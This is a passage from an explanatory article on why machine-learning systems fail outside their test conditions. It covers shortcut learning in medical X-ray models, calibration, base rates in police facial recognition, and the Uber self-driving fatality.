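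Take a test set with equal numbers of cows and camels, where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand:

accuracy = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 95%

If a photographer then puts the animals on random backgrounds, half of the cows stand on grass and half of the camels on sand, so accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

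Training can favour the background even if the model can recognise the animal by its shape. Suppose the shape gives the right answer 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the two cues disagree, the background is right about twice as often as the shape (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.05 × 0.90), so following the background gives a better score. More photographs with the same pattern, or a larger model, would help only if they raised accuracy on shape above 95%. Photographs of cows on beaches help more directly, because they make the background less reliable.

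About 50 of the 1,000 test images show an animal on the unusual background, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. These errors lower the overall score by only about five percentage points, so the problem is easy to miss unless the results are broken down by background.

Real shortcuts can be just as crude. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous.

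### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Radiology studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sites but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 seems to have come from recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one reached 0.861, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other X-rays from NIH. That rule can't distinguish between X-rays from the same hospital, and the network's AUC within a single hospital was 0.805 for Mount Sinai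 and 0.733 for NIH.

To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the source hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the experiment is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, since the link between hospital and disease was the only thing deliberately changed. The cue would have been difficult to remove because most parts of the image helped to identify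 the hospital, including the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. In a typical NIH X-ray, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

COVID-19 produced a more extreme case. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington's Allen School trained networks on data modelled on that of published COVID-19 detectors (Allen School, 2021). They worried that if all the positive X-rays come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, a network only has to tell the collections apart. Their networks did well on held-back images from the original data, but accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals. The researchers traced many predictions to text markers and the patient's position. Networks trained on a second dataset, from a single region, showed a similar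 drop, so collecting images in one region wasn't a sufficient fix. The team audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce many different ones (Physics World, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

Researchers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic model could use the same cue. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection from computer scientists, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can only find cues that somebody thought to build a detective for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality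 Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data doesn't necessarily reduce shortcut learning, but that less biased and more accurately annotated data can.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could score well on external X-rays and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

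### External tests of medical imaging models since 2025

External validation means testing a model on data from institutions that had no part in its development. Recent results vary a lot.

| Task | AUC on data from the original source | AUC on external data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuberculosis on chest X-rays | 0.999 | 0.629 |
| Eight chest findings, tested at Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Ten chest findings, tested in Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 |
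| Prostate cancer on MRI | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| COVID-19, influenza or neither on chest CT | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Eye tumours | 0.864 | 0.931 |

The tuberculosis result is from Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. They trained a ResNet-50 on one public collection, and it scored 0.629 on each of two others. The Stanford and Hanoi rows describe one type of network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained on NIH X-rays for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

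The prostate and CT studies appear in a review by Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*. Across its six studies, the median loss in AUC was only about 0.03, but a small loss in AUC doesn't guarantee that errors stay rare. In one study that reported no AUC, a neck fracture detector kept its recall at about 85% on older trauma patients, while its false positive rate rose from 6% to 30%. Six studies are too few to establish a typical loss. Suleman and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 81% of 86 algorithms did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

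The eye-tumour row comes from *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review in which three externally tested models performed about as well as before, or better. The external patients may have been easier to classify, or their labels more accurate, so these results don't show that the models themselves improved in the new setting.

Buyers of a finished product need to know its error rates at the default threshold. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates for 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Recall ranged from 64% for partly collapsed lung tissue to 91% for fractures, and false positive rates ranged from 2% to 18%. All the patients had also had a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than most people who get a chest X-ray.

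Large-scale prior training seems to help hospitals adapt a model. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that partner institutions got better results from radiology models with this training than from models trained from scratch, especially where local data were scarce. The partners trained the models further on their own data, so this isn't evidence that the models would have worked there unmodified.

Many developers still don't run an external test. Only 11 of the 40 studies in the August 2026 review *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* used external data. Performance can drop even on a second dataset from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 model's AUC was 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second such dataset, which overlapped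 with the first in time but extended almost a year further.

### Underspecification

Shortcuts explain why a model fails, but not why two models with the same training and score can fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

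In the earlier example of the cows, recognising backgrounds gave a better score than recognising shapes, so training favoured backgrounds. But if every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that recognises shapes and a network that recognises backgrounds both score 100%. Which one the developers get may then depend on the random numbers that training starts from.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in those random numbers. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent ± the standard deviation between copies. The two types of damage come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

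| | ImageNet | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 25.9 ± 0.2 |
| BiT | 86.2 ± 0.1 | 55.5 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary images, but the spread between ResNet-50 copies was over 20 times as large on pixelated ones. The larger model was far more accurate under every condition. Its copies differed less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, so scale and extra data raised average accuracy without removing the uncertainty about how a particular copy would perform.

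D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on that camera than on the standard test set. The confidence scores of two copies were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

Developers can check for underspecification by training several copies of a model and testing them under the conditions they care about. If every copy's score drops by about the same amount, the cause is more likely a shift or a shortcut they share. If the scores vary widely, developers can pick a copy that does well and confirm the choice on fresh data. More training data helps if it includes cases where the candidate rules disagree, such as a cow on sand. A buyer should repeat local tests after a software update, because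 a retrained model may behave differently in the field even if its benchmark score is unchanged.

### Why confidence can stay high

Suppose the classifier that looks only at backgrounds reports 95% confidence in every answer. On the original pictures of cows and camels, it is right 95% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. When the backgrounds are randomized, it still finds grass or sand in every picture and reports 95% confidence, but it is right only half the time.

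Ordinary networks have the same weakness. They usually calculate confidence by comparing the scores of the classes they were trained on, which does not measure how far an image is from the training data. The US Air Force reportedly had this problem with an experimental target recogniser that was confident and mostly wrong.

To measure miscalibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. With n_b answers in bin b and n in total,

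expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence − share correct|

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

In this invented example, the error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. The background classifier's error rises from 0 to 0.45.

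Akhtar and colleagues sorted images into 15 bins by each model's tuberculosis score, then compared the scores in each bin with the share of images labeled as tuberculosis. Two medical models had almost the same AUC on their main benchmark, 0.795 and 0.800, but calibration errors of 0.089 and 0.257. A low calibration error isn't sufficient either, because a program that gave every patient the average risk would have an error of zero but be useless for choosing whom to treat.

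Miscalibration does the most harm when people keep the same threshold on new data. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one network from NIH to Stanford X-rays without changing its threshold, recall for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of the 121 X-rays that showed it. The network was still good at ranking X-rays with fluid above those without, with an AUC above 0.82, but nearly all the X-rays with fluid now scored below the threshold. Akhtar and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 95% recall on one collection and applied them to other test sets. Recall stayed at 95% or more in only 4 of 16 cases.

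A hospital can usually repair this by choosing a new threshold or rescaling the scores, using a few hundred of its own labelled cases, if they include enough patients with the disease. A larger model or more data from the original hospital would not replace those local labels.

Confidence scores can help sort cases even when the stated percentages are wrong. In Hanoi, 57% of the positive findings from Chapagai and colleagues' network were false. Keeping only the half with scores furthest above the threshold reduced this to 42%. Heat maps that highlight the image regions behind a decision, which vendors often offer as a safeguard, added little. Combining them with confidence, using settings tuned at NIH, didn't raise the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011 at any site. Retuning the combination with each hospital's own labels raised the AUC for detecting missed findings by up to 0.052,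 but didn't improve detection of false positives.

### Faults in the test set

Sometimes the original score was wrong or measured performance on an easier task. The simplest case is leakage, where test images or near-copies of them get into the training data. If a model has memorised 10% of the test images and gets 80% of the others right, it will score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

In medical datasets, test data can leak into training through shared patients as well as shared images. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 people, an average of 3.6 each, so splitting the images at random would put many people in both the training and test sets. Zech and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same set wherever the data identified the patient.

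To find copies across collections, Akhtar and colleagues shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels, reduced it to a 64-bit fingerprint and flagged pairs whose fingerprints differed by at most four bits. Similar fingerprints don't prove that two images are copies, and no radiologist checked the pairs. After the researchers removed every flagged image and retrained their tuberculosis network, the difference between its original and external scores narrowed but didn't disappear.

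Larger training sets make leakage harder to rule out. One model in the same study had trained on data from a collection that the researchers used for testing. For other models, the training data were so large or so poorly documented that outsiders could not check for overlap.

Label errors can raise or lower a score. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, and a model classifies 95% of the images correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, it will score 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. If it has learned the labellers' mistakes from the training data, its score can exceed its true accuracy. Poor labels in the original test set can also hide a drop in performance at a new site. Chapagai and colleagues think the higher AUC in Hanoi reflects cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on them, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written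 reports. Having several experts relabel a sample of the test set would reveal such errors, which more training images can't correct.

Test sets can also be too easy because their makers left out difficult cases. Akhtar and colleagues tested four models on the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays, first against 800 healthy people and then against 800 people with other illnesses. The second comparison is more like a clinic full of coughing patients, and in it the models' AUCs were 0.075 to 0.306 lower. MedSigLIP's fell the most, from 0.953 to 0.647. On another collection, its AUC for tuberculosis against pneumonia was 0.331, so it usually gave the pneumonia patient the higher tuberculosis score.

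Some exclusions are reasonable but change what the result means. Basar and colleagues did not count disease as missed if it was visible on CT but not on the X-ray, such as nodules smaller than 6 millimetres. That is fair, because software that receives only the X-ray can't find what the X-ray doesn't show, however good the model is. But suppose 100 patients have a disease, 20 of the cases are invisible on X-ray, and the software finds 80% of the rest. Its reported recall is 80%, but it has found only 64 of the 100 cases. Buyers can uncover this by asking how many cases were excluded and why.

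### Failures between sensor and action

A hospital's scanner takes an image, software converts and shrinks it, the model scores it, and a doctor decides what to do. If five such steps each worked for 98% of patients and their failures were independent, all five would work for only about 90% of patients.

The reversed X-rays at Mount Sinai are an example of a difference that arises before images reach the model. Zech and colleagues noticed them only when they inspected the images by hand. They also point out that shrinking a full X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for networks, can remove details a radiologist would need.

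The software around a model can matter as much as the image. Some medical models compare an X-ray with written descriptions, so the wording is part of the classifier. Akhtar and colleagues tested one such model on the same images, replacing several clinical descriptions with a single pair saying that tuberculosis was "present" or "absent", and AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.622. A hospital that installs the same model with different wording can't rely on the published score.

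Engineers can locate faults of this kind by running the same case through the test set-up and the hospital's own, saving the data after every step, and finding the first step where the two differ. More training data can make a model tolerate some variation in its inputs, but a larger model can't recover a detail that an earlier step deleted. Even a correct alert helps only if it reaches a doctor in time and changes the treatment, which is why medicine also relies on clinical trials.

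## What happens when the system searches for something very rare?

Even pneumonia, at 1.2% of the NIH chest X-rays, is common compared with the targets of many police and security systems. A camera at a railway station may scan 100,000 people to find ten on a watchlist. When targets are that rare, a system that wrongly flags only a tiny share of the people it scans can still produce mostly false alerts.

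### How the base rate determines precision

The base rate is how common the target is among everything the system examines. Call it b, and let r be the recall and f the false positive rate. If N people walk past a camera, bN of them are targets, and the system flags r × bN of those. It also flags f × (1 − b)N of the others. Precision is the correct share of all these flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

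Bayes' rule applies here too. Suppose 100,000 people pass a police camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist of people the police are looking for. The system has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the watchlist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 109 | 99,891 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts are correct, so precision is about 8%. The system still correctly classifies 99.9% of the people who pass, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. On a test set where half the faces were on the watchlist, the same system would have a precision of 99.9%.

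Better recall would hardly help here. If the system caught all ten wanted people, precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 47%, and using the same system in a place where wanted people are ten times as common would have the same effect.

### Where to set the threshold

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. Raising the threshold removes false alerts, but it also removes some correct ones, because a wanted person who is looking down or standing in shadow may score no higher than a stranger who resembles them.

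The size of the trade-off depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. The table below assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the example above.

| False positive rate | Recall | Wanted people missed (of 10) | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 98% | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.0 | 100 | 8% |
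| 0.01% | 74% | 2.6 | 10 | 43% |
| 0.001% | 54% | 4.6 | 1 | 84% |

The best row depends on what happens after an alert. 100 false alerts may be tolerable if each only leads an officer to look at two photographs, but even one may be too many if it leads armed police to stop somebody.

Users don't always know that they have this choice. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts a dispute over Amazon's program Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which suited tasks like finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU answered that a program with an unsafe default and little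 guidance was dangerous in itself. The test didn't measure Rekognition at its recommended setting, but a police force that kept the default would have got the same results.

The length of the watchlist matters too, because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on it. If a single comparison gives a false match with probability m, and the list has n people, then

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, or about n × m when this is small.

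If m, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in a million, a list of 10,000 people would produce a false alert for about 1% of passers-by. A threshold that works well for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison, can therefore be far too loose for scanning a crowd.

### Police trials of live facial recognition

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist in real time. British Transport Police tested it at London stations in 2026. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that they scanned more than 500,000 faces for about £320,000 and got one false match, with no arrests directly from the technology. *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's reporting by the Russian newspaper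 Российская газета, adds that the trial had 18 stages over half a year and that the false match was the only alert.

Other forces have reported many more arrests. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), also based on reporting by The Guardian, gives the results of a five-month trial of 100 deployments at 43 locations in Western Australia. London's Metropolitan Police published figures for the year to September 2025 in an annual report.

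| Force | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Transport Police | over 500,000 | 1 | about 2 | 0 |
| Western Australia Police | 1,380,882 | 9 | 6.5 | 122 |
| Metropolitan Police | over 3 million | 10 | about 3 | 962 |

These false positive rates are at least 150 times lower than the 0.1% in the example. If each arrest in Western Australia followed its own correct alert, at least 122 of the 131 alerts (93%) were correct. The same calculation gives 99% for the Metropolitan Police. So if the forces counted their false alerts correctly, critics are wrong about these two deployments when they argue that most live alerts must be false because wanted people are rare.

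An independent review of the Metropolitan Police's first facial recognition trials could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct (cited in Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025, *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*).

The choice of denominator can still mislead. Police in Western Australia gave an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. The figure is a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate, since almost everyone scanned was not on the list, but an officer can't use it to judge how likely an alert is to be wrong. That requires dividing the false alerts by the total number of alerts, which was small. At the Perth Royal Show, for instance, 223,749 scans led to 15 alerts, three arrests and seven "interactions" with registered sex offenders. The police commissioner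 said that officers had approached someone after each of the nine false alerts, but that none led to an arrest or a complaint.

British Transport Police had a false positive rate at least as low, yet the precision of their trial was zero. One false match in 500,000 scans is too few to estimate the rate precisely (at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about one in 100,000), but it is enough to show that false alerts were rare. We can't tell why there were no correct alerts, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed the cameras. If recall was 90%, the chance of missing two out of two wanted people was only 1%, so probably almost no one on the list came through. But if recall was 20%, the chance of missing ten out of ten was 11%, so many wanted people could have passed unnoticed.

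Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras, blamed the difficulty of choosing the right place, time and watchlist when the people on the list also have to be there. He said the technology works, but that deterring shoplifters in a supermarket is a very different task from catching people on public transport. British Transport Police have since announced that they will also use the technology on the Underground (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). More scans of the same kind would make the estimate of the false positive rate more precise but would not reveal the recall.

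### Measuring missed people with volunteers

Testers can measure recall if the police add volunteers to the watchlist and ask them to walk past the cameras. The testers then know how many targets passed and can count how many the system missed. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did this for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and published the results in 2023. At a threshold of 0.60 on the software's scale, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers. It gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and for about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The formula for watchlist length predicts this tenfold difference.

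Lower thresholds produced more false alerts, which disproportionately affected Black people. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups.

Combining the 89% recall with the Metropolitan Police's later false alert count would be a mistake. Ten false alerts in over three million scans is about one in 300,000, a fiftieth of the rate the laboratory measured with the longer watchlist. New software may account for some of the improvement, but a stricter threshold would also reduce false alerts, and it would lower recall. The police would have to repeat the volunteer test at their current settings to learn the recall that goes with the recent count.

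Unlike volunteers, people wanted by the police have a reason to avoid the camera, and might pull up a hood or turn away. Canmetin and colleagues also point out that the laboratory's test had too few people aged 12 to 18 and none under 12, although there are concerns about police stopping schoolchildren after alerts. The test's results are good evidence about adults who walk past normally, but weaker for everyone else.

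### What NIST tests

Vendors more often cite the evaluations by NIST, the US standards institute. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs that the companies can't see, which makes it hard to tune an algorithm to the test.

Face recognition tests cover either verification (one-to-one matching), where the algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person, or identification (one-to-many matching), where it searches a gallery for the person in a new photograph. For searches, NIST (2021) reports how often the algorithm fails to find a person who is in the gallery, and how often a search for a person outside the gallery wrongly returns someone. It also distinguishes searches with a threshold, which return only faces that score high enough, from investigations, which return a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores,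 and leave the decision to a human.

The best results are very good. FAS gives these figures:

| Task | How often the algorithm accepts a wrong person | How often the best algorithm misses the right one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing two mugshots (March 2026) | 1 in 1 million comparisons | 1 in 500 |
| Searching 1.6 million mugshots (2025) | 0.3% of searches | 1 in 2,000 |

If British Transport Police had searched that gallery for each of the 500,000 faces they scanned, a false alert in 0.3% of searches would still have meant 1,500 false alerts. But a live watchlist is much shorter. If false matches rise in proportion to its length, a list of 10,000 people at the same threshold would give about nine. The low false alert counts in recent police trials are therefore unsurprising given NIST's results on good photographs.

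The most accurate systems have continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It said it had cut its errors in searches of visa and border photographs by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry, but gave no error rates. The same month, Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported that the gaps between vendors were narrowing.

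### Why NIST's conditions differ from police use

Most police searches begin with a picture from a security camera or a phone, and few of NIST's test photographs look like that. In 2019, NIST's search tests covered more than 30.2 million still photographs of 14.4 million people. Most were mugshots, and the others included webcam and profile pictures. The reports did not cover video, which NIST had evaluated separately, or the accuracy of human examiners.

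Accuracy varies a lot even within NIST's collection. FAS reports that the best algorithm for mugshot searches missed about one person in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs, against one in 500 under the easier conditions. *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, says the best algorithm makes seven times as many errors on webcam-quality images as on good ones. A kiosk photograph usually shows someone standing still and close to the camera, so pictures from a street camera are probably even harder to match. Nobody has a large collection of such pictures with confirmed identities, so nobody knows how much accuracy falls.

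Canmetin and colleagues also object that some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, far more than the 12 million in NIST's largest gallery, and that false matches become more likely as a gallery grows. They add that the people in a test set may differ from those the police scan.

The second objection matters most for false alerts. NIST found that algorithms miss correct matches at similar rates across demographic groups but accept wrong matches at very different rates. FAS reports that, among the ten best algorithms, false positives were on average 23 times as common for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe. If 10% of the people passing a camera had a false positive rate 23 times that of the others, they would account for 72% of the false alerts. In the Metropolitan Police's figures, eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. The sample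 is small, and the result also depends on where the police put their cameras, but the disparity is in the direction one would expect from NIST's tests.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of the vendor ROC, told FAS that his company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. In the same example, that would give the 10% only 14% of the false alerts. FAS also notes that NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and that cameras and labelling errors may differ between countries.

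### Blurred, dark and sideways faces

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), Cuellar, To and Mehrotra of the University of Pennsylvania tried to measure the effect of poor images directly. They generated 50,000 artificial faces with a neural network, which let them change one property at a time and always know the correct answer. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution.

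Each run used a gallery of 167 faces and searched it with 167 altered faces, 83 of which belonged to people in the gallery. The searches used ArcFace, an openly available recognition model, at the threshold its developers recommend. There were 256 runs, each with new samples.

Misses became more common as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly became rarer, and peaked near the original image quality. Cuellar and colleagues think this is because blurring lowers every similarity score, so fewer pairs of strangers reach the threshold. But low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false positives. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Error rates were consistently higher for women and Black people, and highest for Black women.

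The fall in false positives would not protect someone in an investigation that always returns the most similar faces. Blur lowers strangers' scores in such a search too, but without a threshold, one of them still ranks first.

The experiment shows how each kind of damage affects one model, but a police force can't assume it would see the same error rates. The searched image was an edited copy of the picture in the gallery, whereas a real suspect may have aged or grown a beard since the mugshot. Real images also tend to be dark, blurred and badly angled at once, and the researchers did not test combinations. The gallery held only 167 faces. Another program assigned race and gender, and the study assumed it made no mistakes. The test may also have been too harsh, because the software had to process images even when it couldn't find a face in them.

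Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition is still more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite false positive rates of 0.0001% for face recognition and 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. But the face recognition rate comes from good photographs and applies to a single comparison. At that rate, a search of 12 million faces would return about 12 wrong people.

Developers reply that the technology is improving fastest on difficult images. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk at a NIST conference, compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed, but errors on faces turned by more than 45 degrees had fallen by more than two-thirds. Given a profile photograph, several algorithms ranked the right person first among 1.6 million about 95% of the time.

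Klare thinks some of the remaining mugshot errors may be impossible to fix, such as those caused by identical twins or wrong labels. In 2021, NIST removed faulty images from the test set, including faces on T-shirts and tattoos, and every algorithm's miss rate fell.

This is good evidence that a turned head doesn't necessarily defeat a modern system. It is weaker evidence about street cameras because, as Klare acknowledges, profile mugshots are sharp and well lit. Testing whether a system ranks the right person first also doesn't measure how often it gives false alerts when the person pictured isn't in the gallery. Klare wants NIST to add a continuing test on unconstrained images, and to measure misses at much stricter thresholds, set to give one false match in 10 million or 100 million comparisons.

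Low image quality scores do not always predict failures in face matching, according to tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026). A police force that rejected images because a program rated them as poor could throw away usable pictures.

### How people handle an alert

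In theory, human review can improve precision a lot. If an officer accepts 95% of the 9 correct alerts in the earlier example and rejects 90% of the 100 false ones, about 8.6 correct and 10 false alerts remain, so precision rises from 8% to 46%.

The calculation assumes that the officer can recognise the software's mistakes. FAS doubts this, because the software is often more accurate than people and its mistakes tend to occur on difficult pairs of faces. The Policing Project adds that people are bad at matching unfamiliar faces and tend to trust a computer's answer too much. A false match from a large gallery is especially hard to recognise, because the software picked that person out of millions for looking like the suspect.

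Investigative searches can also fail because the culprit isn't in the gallery, in which case every face the software returns is wrong. Suppose the culprit is in the gallery in 60% of searches, and the software ranks the culprit first in 90% of those. The top result is then correct in only 54% of all searches, so police need separate evidence before they arrest anyone.

Police have not always corroborated a match before making an arrest. FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The search had used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police arrested him without other evidence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage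 showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Weapon detectors face an even lower base rate. Suppose 150 schools each get one false gun alert a year, and a real gun appears on camera at one of the schools once every two years. The schools would get 300 false alerts for every real gun. Staff would have good reason to doubt any single alert, but also to fear ignoring it.

In October 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who was outside with a bag of crisps after football practice. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal, who hadn't realised this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student,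 searched him and found no weapon.

The detector's false alert was the first mistake, and the reviewers corrected it. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alerts, but the school could also have prevented this outcome by sending every cancellation to everyone who received the original alert and requiring staff to check an alert's status before calling the police.

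## Which unusual scenes defeat self-driving cars?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away. At about 44 miles per hour, the car could have stopped within about 28 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it had enough time to avoid her. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone.

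In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a timeline of how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unidentified object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
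| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unidentified object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unidentified object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

To estimate how fast something is moving, software needs at least two positions:

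velocity = (position now − earlier position) / time between them

Each time the classification changed, Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. With only one position left, it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted, the software predicted that she would move along the lane next to the car's, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 5.6 metres, or about one and a half lanes, in four seconds, but the software kept discarding the positions that showed this movement.

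The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to keep false alarms from causing needless braking, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object.

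A benchmark that scores single frames would have counted several wrong labels here but would not have shown how the changes between labels affected the predicted path.

### Detection, interpretation and planning

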